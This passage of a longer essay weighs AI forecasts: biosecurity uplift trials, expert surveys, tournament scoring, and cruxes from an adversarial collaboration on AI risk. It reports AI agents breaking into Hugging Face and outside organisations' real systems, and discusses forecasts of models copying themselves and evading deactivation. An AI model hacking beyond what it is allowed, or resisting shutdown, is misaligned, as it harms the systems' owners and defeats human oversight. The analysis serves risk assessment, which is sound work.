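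Newer models also have weaknesses. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects and asked them what to do next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria. The test had just 20 tasks, and the marking rewarded agreement with the laboratory's actual decision, which may not have been the only sensible choice. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, introduces a benchmark of routine laboratory work, arguing that tests built from the tidy charts in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of real experiments.

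In biology, people who judge by capability trends have several years of rising scores on written tests but only one large trial of what those scores mean in a laboratory, so they have no trend in laboratory results to extend. Vaccaro and colleagues propose fitting a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, so that researchers wouldn't have to repeat a human trial for every model. This is a sensible idea, but fitting the formula would require many more trials.

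### Precautions and forecasts

Without waiting for the trial, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because, according to Hindustan Times, they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. People worried about the trend cite these decisions as evidence of danger. Critics answer, correctly, that failing to rule out a danger is different from finding one. But the trial doesn't rule out that AI could double novices' success either, so someone who wants proof of safety could read it and still keep the precautions in place.

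Brent and McKelvey (2025) thought the evidence already went further than that. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* concluded that existing models could guide motivated users. This claim is about highly motivated people, while the trial measured the average result among paid volunteers, most of them undergraduates. Both can be true, because the danger may depend on a few unusually able or determined people whose results hardly affect the average.

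For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a strong record on short-range questions. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a team of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025.

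Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk was already about five times their baseline. Yet when the institute surveyed a different group of 77 forecasters later that year, the median was again 0.3%. Perhaps passing the test seemed less important once it had happened, or perhaps people answer questions about a hypothetical future differently from questions about the present. In both cases, forecasting the risk that would follow from a given AI capability is an unreliable way to estimate when a danger will arrive.

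The later group also predicted the outcome of the Active Site trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median predictions with the results.

| Forecasters | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

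Forecasters had expected the written milestone too late and the practical benefit too early, so they were not consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI. After seeing the results, the group lowered its median estimate of the risk slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems about right, because the results came from one trial with a wide uncertainty interval, and the models it tested were already going out of date.

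The forecasters also said that their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a new trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. That increase is much less than fivefold, presumably because an attacker also needs materials, a motive and a way to avoid getting caught. The first survey suggests that policy matters about as much. In a scenario where AI lets half of all non-experts make influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies guard against *jailbreaks* (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders.

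### Where the approaches now agree

Some dangers have already occurred. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and in similar incidents Anthropic's agents got into the real systems of outside organisations during cyber tests. AISI had used simulated networks, which left open whether its results would carry over to real ones. The incidents show that agents can get into some real systems, but not that they could defeat the best defences.

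People who judge the risk of cyberattacks by current systems and people who judge it by trends can now cite much of the same evidence. They still disagree about how well defenders will cope and how much time defenders have. AISI's changing estimates don't settle how much time is left. If a dangerous attack requires a horizon ten times as long as today's, it is about 27 months away with a doubling time of eight months, or about 16 months away with a doubling time of 4.7 months. Nobody knows whether ten is the right multiple.

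There has been much less convergence in biology because human trials are slow. METR (2026) reports that Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Such delays are common in other fields too. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median randomised trial in medicine tested a model released 21 months earlier. By contrast, AISI published its cyber results for Mythos Preview within weeks of Anthropic announcing the model.

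Repeating the laboratory trial with newer models would help, but a repeat of the same size might be inconclusive. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expect 7% of people with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. With about 77 people in each group, even 11% would be hard to distinguish from the 6.6% who succeeded without AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling, from 6.6% to about 13%, researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site had.

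## How the forecasts have turned out

Forecasters expected AI to help novices in Active Site's laboratory trial more than it did, but they have usually underestimated how well AI systems will score on tests. The best evidence of this underestimation comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out.

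### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. They each made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions with a team and revised their forecasts. They also wrote down their reasons, and the best explanations won prizes.

A forecaster in 2022 can't be rewarded in time for being right about 2100, so the institute used *reciprocal scoring* for questions about dates after 2030. Participants gave their own estimates and also guessed those of the other experts and superforecasters, and the most accurate guessers got the highest scores. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median estimates of the danger from AI.

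| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that the two groups would persuade each other. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even though there was a financial incentive to persuade others.

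### Benchmark scores

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by then. Four of the 38 were about AI's performance on tests. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
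| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four, the superforecasters by more. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, had published professional forecasters' predictions for June 2022, which were also too low. They expected the best score on MATH to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best model scored 67.5%. Google's Minerva model, which achieved the 50.3%, came out in the tournament's first month, so participants had four months to take this warning into account.

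The olympiad also allowed a rare direct comparison between Christiano, who forecasts from trends, and Yudkowsky, who distrusts them. Christiano had given AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but a single result that favours him by two to one is very weak evidence.

The institute compared the participants' forecasts with two mechanical rules on all 38 questions. One rule assumed that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either rule. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule, and the evidence that it beat the no-change rule is weak.

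That is the closest anyone has come to a fair test of the two methods, though it wasn't mainly about AI. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have produced very poor forecasts of AI test scores, which rose faster than most participants expected.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute says the panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In late 2025 the panel forecast scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after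 the survey closed. One reader commented that the section had only 15 problems at the time. The difference between 14% and 33% is therefore about three problems, and earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them. The experts were still wrong, but describing the result as "five years early" overstates the surprise.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR added Claude Mythos Preview, at 3 hours 6 minutes, before the survey closed.

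These forecasters expected progress to continue. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling every seven months, the rate METR first reported for 2019 to 2025, so the typical expert's answer matched a trend forecast based on the slower of the available rates. Doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours. METR later found that GPT-6 Astra can handle tasks of about a working week at 50% success, which probably puts its 80% horizon beyond all three medians.

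### A trend forecast about forecasting

A trend line has done especially well on ForecastBench, the institute's test of how well language models predict real events. The test scores forecasters by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and someone who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25.

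In October 2025 superforecasters had a score of 0.081 and the best model 0.101 (lower is better), and models were improving by about 0.016 a year. Extending that trend in a straight line, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Nate Silver had expected this to take 10 to 15 years and Tyler Cowen one or two, according to another version of the paper. LEAP's median forecasts for when AI would beat the superforecasters' score were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

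The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. The claim is weaker than it sounds because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate statistically how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that collecting new predictions would fix this only temporarily. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but it also cites independent evidence that professional forecasters had beaten AI "by a large margin" in every quarterly competition on Metaculus. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses, also puts AI behind the professionals, though ahead of the public.

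If parity has arrived, the straight-line extrapolation predicted its date to within months, while most people's forecasts were off by years. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events still holds for now, because the institute's results fit parity better than an AI lead.

### Jobs and products

Forecasts about practical effects have more often predicted too much change. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, marks this as a miss. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since the forecast. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only image analysis,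 and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Radiologists also advise other doctors and talk to patients, so software that reads scans well doesn't replace them. Hinton's forecast failed mainly in the step from test performance to hospital use, which is where Narayanan and Kapoor expect such forecasts to fail. He now thinks he has also made the opposite mistake, greatly underestimating AI's progress when he believed, until 2022, that AI smarter than people was at least 30 years away.

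By September 2026, the ledger listed five forecasts as settled, with only the olympiad gold medal marked as a hit. The four misses were Hinton's forecast, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews the previous 18 months and reaches what sounds like the opposite conclusion. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months mostly took six to 18. Both accounts can be right. If an executive promises something in six months and it takes 12, the ledger counts it as a miss, but Todd treats it as a six-month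 error, which is small compared with that of a survey that expected the same thing in 2030.

The tournament's participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million tonnes a year and the median expert 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Raising a benchmark score requires only a better model, while making hydrogen cheap requires factories, customers and years of construction. The spread of AI through hospitals and offices probably has more in common with making hydrogen cheap than with raising scores on the MATH benchmark.

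Spending on AI itself is an exception. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* cites a leaked figure of $63 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

On jobs and products, people who expected little visible change within a few years have been more accurate than people who assumed that workplaces would change as fast as AI capabilities. But the record is mostly a few famous predictions with short deadlines, so it can't show who is right about the next decade. The tournament's questions about employment in rich countries and the software industry's share of the American economy won't have answers until 2030.

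### Dates that moved both ways

*AI 2027* made many predictions about both measurable progress and events. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario in early 2026, it found that measurable progress had been roughly two thirds as fast as predicted. At that pace, developments that the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after its publication, would arrive around April 2028. The project had predicted progress that was too fast, but someone who expected 2027 to look like 2025 would also have failed to predict a great deal of the measured progress.

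During 2025, three of the project's researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, pushed back their dates for AGI, and so did the Metaculus community. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026), a LessWrong post. The project's most recent revision, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), moved its dates slightly earlier still. The project forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The first version of its model relied on METR's time horizon, so a few surprising measurements could shift the date a lot.

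A forecaster who could tell which way the next revision would go ought to make it immediately, as the LessWrong post also argues. Honest revisions should therefore be hard to predict, and some will cancel out earlier ones, so reversing direction within about a year is not necessarily dithering.

LEAP has measured changes of mind more systematically by asking the same people the same question nine months apart. It used Silver's Technological Richter Scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, experts' average expectation for AI by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. But individual answers moved in both directions, as 15% of these participants raised theirs by more than one point and 11% lowered theirs by as much.

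Superforecasters have also come to expect AGI about as soon as experts do. In the 2022 tournament, their median date for advanced AI was 2060, compared with 2046 for the experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. In 2026, LEAP asked its panelists when AGI would arrive if it came before 2100, and the medians were 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. The two surveys defined the event differently and asked different people, so the comparison is rough.

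Some forecasters have explained why they changed their minds. Todd argued in a March 2025 article that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics accused him of believing company hype. When he reread the article, he decided that his figures for the end of 2026 had been too low. Greenblatt admitted that he had badly underestimated the speedup at Anthropic. Robert de Neufville, who writes the newsletter Telling the Future, claimed in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In the newsletter's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says the models are now close. He now thinks intuitive judgement matters less than he had assumed, because an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. He also works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.

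Forecasts based on difficulty have also moved earlier. In 2023 Tom Davidson added recursive self-improvement to Cotra's brain-based model, which brought its median date for AGI forward from 2053 to 2043. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls even 2043 a little late. Neither date has been proved wrong. Cotra gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, so its arrival in 2030 would count against her model without refuting it. Apart from Yudkowsky's olympiad estimate, people who reason from difficulty have made few forecasts that anyone can score yet.

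### Which forecasts get a score

These forecasts are not a random sample. People still repeat Hinton's remark about radiologists because it was vivid and wrong, and the University of Pennsylvania's S-curve became well known because a new model overshot it almost at once. The ledger collects "the loudest public predictions", which tend to be extreme, while Todd scored a period in which AI progressed unusually fast. It isn't surprising, then, that the ledger shows too much optimism and Todd found too little.

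The choice of benchmarks also favours people who expect fast progress. Researchers build tests that current models mostly fail and lose interest in a test once models pass it. The best score on a new benchmark is often below 10% when forecasters first see it, so it has far more room to rise than to fall. A forecasting question also needs a clear answer by a fixed date, which favours verifiable tasks, where AI has improved fastest. There is no comparable set of scored forecasts for judgement tasks.

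There are also fewer independent tests than there seem to be. In the tournament, the experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to all four AI results. If the four were independent, the evidence in the experts' favour would multiply:

(21.4/9.3) × (25/7.2) × (43.5/20.1) × (8.6/2.3) ≈ 65

Language models improved faster than expected in general, and that one surprise raised all four results, so they may amount to a single test. A single test of average strength would give odds of only about 3 to 1, whereas odds of 65 to 1 would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

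### Catastrophe

No approach has a track record on catastrophe, and waiting would add very little evidence. The superforecasters gave a 99.99% chance that AI would cause no catastrophe by 2030, and the experts gave 99.65%, so getting to 2030 without one would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003. Getting to 2100 without one would raise the factor to 0.979/0.88, or about 1.1. A catastrophe by 2100 would favour the experts by almost six to one, but that evidence would come too late to be of much use.

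The institute had hoped to overcome this problem by checking whether people who were accurate in the short run held particular views about the long run, but the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. Experts therefore gain little extra authority on extinction from being right about the olympiad, and superforecasters gain little from their success with elections and wars.

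Participants who did better on reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' answers, gave lower estimates of every risk. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among all superforecasters and 0.088% among the top fifth. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting one another, which may mean only that they belong to a small community whose members talk a lot. Predicting the group's answers is also doubtful evidence of good judgment about AI, because the group underestimated AI on all four tests.

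Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that both sides looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when an embarrassing score was a more remote prospect. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. That pattern fits the explanation, but it would also appear if the danger does lie mainly in the distant future, so it can't show that the worried group is wrong.

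The choice of participants may have widened the gap. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more concerned about AI, wrote on LessWrong that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he dealt with. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the remaining experts may have been unusually committed to the subject.

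Very small probabilities are also hard to elicit. In a separate survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute, answers given as odds, such as one in a million, implied a risk of extinction about a million times lower than answers given as percentages. Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to the wording, as one of the institute's staff suggested, but the tournament didn't test this. In 2023 the institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI to look for the sources of their disagreement, because scores on short-run forecasts weren't going to settle it.

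## How much of the disagreement about risk this explains

If people disagree about AI risk mainly because they expect different progress over the next few years, their estimates should converge once they learn what happened in those years. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, a study in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change either side's view. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024, and the journal Risk Analysis published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* in 2025.

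### Eight weeks of argument

All 11 sceptics had taken part in the 2022 tournament and had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. The organisers began looking for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the study.

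The project ran through April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on an online forum and spoke to a member of the other group by video every two weeks. The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the population stays below one million or annual world output stays below $1 trillion.

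| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because political and public attention to AI risk had grown after GPT-4 came out, so the arguments account for only part of this small shift. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's case well in a survey at the end.

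People also hold to their views in disputes outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had tried adversarial collaboration reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. The selection of participants also made a shift less likely in the AI case, because the sceptics had already discussed AI risk in the tournament without coming to share the experts' worry.

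### Measuring a crux

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, most of them due to be settled by 2030. Participants then spent about ten minutes each on 33 of the best questions, and about an hour each on four. For every question they estimated the chance of a yes, and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers worked out the chance of catastrophe after a no from the rule that

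P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe if yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe if no)

The question that did most to reduce the groups' disagreement asked whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. The table shows the forecasts of a typical pair, who have the aliases Blake and Yael in the study.

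| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe by 2100, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Catastrophe if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would push them further apart, and a no would bring them closer. The study combined their two forecasts into a 22.2% chance of a yes, which makes the expected gap

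0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

or one point less than the current gap. The study's own measure of disagreement, which uses a logarithmic scale, puts the reduction at 5.35%, equivalent to about 1.2 points.

The expected gap shrinks by one point only because Blake and Yael disagree about how likely a yes is. Calculated with Yael's own 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, since nobody can consistently expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction. The measure therefore shows how much of the gap comes from different forecasts of one near-term event. If Yael accepted Blake's 15% for that event, her estimate of catastrophe would fall only from 22.9% to 21.1%.

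Rosenberg and colleagues also describe an imaginary pair whose dispute is about near-term progress. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely if it doesn't. Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Finding out who was right about growth would remove nearly all their disagreement about extinction. No question in the study came close to doing this for the real groups.

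### What would change people's minds

The METR question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, counting its ten-minute and hour-long versions together. The runner-up, on whether an AI would write and deploy better AI-writing software without being asked, was the best crux for only seven pairs. The median sceptic put the chance of a yes to the METR question at 1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. A yes would have raised the median sceptic's estimated chance of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%. Some concerned participants thought a yes would show that there was less time left, while others would have been reassured that testers had caught the problem.

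The sceptics' low initial estimates of the risk limit how much the answer to any question could be expected to change them. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it above 1%.

Many popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median person in each group wouldn't have changed their estimate of the risk on learning whether American economic growth averaged 4% a year to 2030, or whether the government required testing before AI systems were deployed. On some questions, the sceptics expected faster progress than the concerned group did. They put the chance of a yes on the AI coding question at 70%, against the concerned group's 65%, and the chance of AI solving novel mathematics problems at 20%, against 10%. The median sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% whichever way the coding question turned out.

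Among the questions due to be answered by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI do what people intend, would halve their estimates of the risk. That question was uninformative for the median sceptic. Its answer would be expected to widen the disagreement between a typical concerned person and a typical sceptic by about 10%, because the likely answer was no, which would make the concerned person more worried without affecting the sceptic.

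Near-term expectations as a whole probably explain more of the disagreement than the roughly 5% for the METR question. Participants didn't say how they would respond if several surprising things happened together, such as AI both evading shutdown and writing its own successors. Adding up the separate effects wouldn't work, because the events are related.

### The next thousand years

The groups' estimates looked much closer when the study asked about a longer period and a broader set of harms: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human wellbeing below 4 on a 10-point scale. The table gives the median estimate of the chance that AI causes at least one of these harms in each period.

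| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because each entry is a separate median. The last row implies that the sceptics put the chance of serious harm at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%. If the sceptics placed their whole 30% before 2100, the gap for that period would shrink from about 27 points to five, so much of this disagreement is about timing. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 in the concerned group, and three sceptics answered "never".

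But the two groups may have been worrying about different disasters. The median estimate of the chance that AI will intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 0.02% among sceptics and 12% among the concerned. The sceptics gave the higher estimate, 4% against 2%, for a large fall in wellbeing caused by human misuse of AI. The similar totals for the next thousand years are therefore only weak evidence that the groups agree about the long-run risk of extinction.

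### Four explanations

Judging AI by trends or by current systems most directly affects what people expect AI to be able to do in the next few years. The METR question is the study's clearest case of disagreement about this, and it accounts for only about a twentieth of the gap for a typical pair.

Disagreement about AI's capability over the rest of the century, at least in its simplest form, explains little more. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in most mental work by 2100. If a catastrophe requires such AI, the chance of catastrophe once it exists is roughly 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. Swapping the two groups' forecasts of whether such AI will arrive would barely change either group's estimate of the risk.

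The sceptics and the concerned participants disagreed much more about how quickly the world would change. The median chance they gave of world output growing by more than 15% in any year before 2070 was 2% among sceptics and 43% among the concerned, and every sceptic gave a lower chance than every concerned participant. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics and delays in adoption. They also gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Capability trends are evidence about some of this, but they provide little evidence about how fast institutions adapt. Agreement about growth would not settle the disagreement about risk either. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower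 one, and four saw no difference.

The groups also started from different probabilities. Sceptics tended to list the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed the things that would have to go right for it to survive. If disaster requires five independent events, each with a 50% chance, its probability is about 3%. If survival requires five such events, the probability of disaster is about 97%. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, and the concerned group from the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. A longer time horizon on METR's chart can't show which comparison is right, or whether a capable AI would have goals that threatened people.

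Finally, the groups had different standards of evidence. If experts agreed by 2030 on a theoretical solution to alignment, the median concerned participant would cut their estimate from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. Sceptics wanted real demonstrations of danger, much as people who judge by current systems do. But the concerned group's long theoretical arguments about what an AI would want are different from a curve fitted to test results. Someone could reasonably trust the curve and reject the theory, so this disagreement only partly overlaps with the one over whether to judge by trends or current systems.

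It is also unclear how far this difference extends beyond AI. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the concerned participants might accept long arguments only about AI. Another reader suggested that these participants need long arguments because they are predicting a break with history, not because they generally prefer them.

Some of the numerical gap may come from different ways of expressing ignorance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. Asked for the chance of rolling a star, one person might count only the certain side and answer 1/6, while another might include the possible ones and answer 4/6, although both know the same facts. CSET suggests reporting both numbers, which it calls Belief and Plausibility. Doing so would show readers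 how much of each estimate rests on evidence. But different ways of expressing ignorance probably can't explain most of the gap between 0.12% and 20%, since the study asked both groups for the same kind of probability.

### Limits of the sample

The study's 22 participants can't represent everyone who argues about AI. The organisers chose them for holding views far apart, so the study can't show what divides people with estimates of 2% and 8%. It also can't show how much of the disagreement between, say, Marcus and Amodei comes from their views of the trend. Rosenberg and colleagues found that, after allowing for chance, many cruxes weren't reliably better than others.

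The conditional forecasts were also unstable. One was conditional on two separate events by 2030 in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. Assuming these events, concerned participants' median estimate of existential catastrophe was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour. The second figure was lower than their estimate without assuming any such events. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. People may also be poor at predicting what would change their estimates. Concerned participants often said that particular policies would hardly affect theirs, yet some lowered them during the project because politicians had started to take notice.

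### Since 2023

Nearly all the questions run until 2030, and the growth question until 2070, so the main test of the forecasts is still to come. The METR question can resolve early only as a yes. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 isn't enough for a yes, because breaking into a company doesn't show that AI agents can also copy themselves, gather resources and resist deactivation.

The attack comes closer to counting as a yes on another question, about whether a developer would try to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $10 million after it did something like hacking on its own initiative. OpenAI's agents seem to have done the hacking, but stopping a group of agents may not count as disabling the system behind them. Even a yes would matter little to the median sceptic, whose risk estimate was 0.20% if the answer was yes and 0.12% if it was no.

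The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel, LEAP, repeats questions to track whether people change their minds, including one asked in 2025 and again in 2026 about AI's impact on society by 2040. But LEAP isn't a follow-up of these 22 people, and someone can come to expect a larger impact on society without expecting AI to kill anyone.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel also considered a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of people. For many of the survey's questions, forecasters had to assume a particular scenario for AI progress. This separates the explanations better, because if two people assume the same progress and still give very different risks, their disagreement must come from something other than the trend.

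## When to act on a forecast and when to wait for a test

People who expect the same progress in AI, and even the same risk from it, can still disagree about what to do now. One may want safeguards before anyone has demonstrated the danger, while another wants to see a test result before adopting them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities grow quickly, but evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

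Acting early can also waste effort on a danger that never comes. Entrenching a bad rule is probably worse than wasting a year of work, because the rule can stay in force for decades. Both sides of the debate face this dilemma. Hinton and Narayanan both advised on the report, and Kapoor was one of its writers, but it makes no specific policy recommendations.

### How early a test has to sound the alarm

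Suppose safeguards against some danger take 12 months to build, and a company starts building them when a test shows that its AI has reached a set level. During those 12 months, the AI's capability grows eightfold if it doubles every four months, and about 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven. If AI becomes dangerous once it can do tasks that take a person 80 hours, the company would have to start when its AI can do 10-hour tasks in the faster case, and about 24-hour tasks in the slower one. If it waited until a test showed that the AI could do 80-hour tasks, the safeguards would arrive a year late.

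Companies also test only at intervals, so a model could pass the trigger level the day after a test. If safeguards take L months, tests are T months apart and the capability doubles every d months, the margin needed between the trigger and the danger is

margin = 2^((L + T)/d)

The table gives this margin for safeguards that take 12 months.

| Time between tests | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
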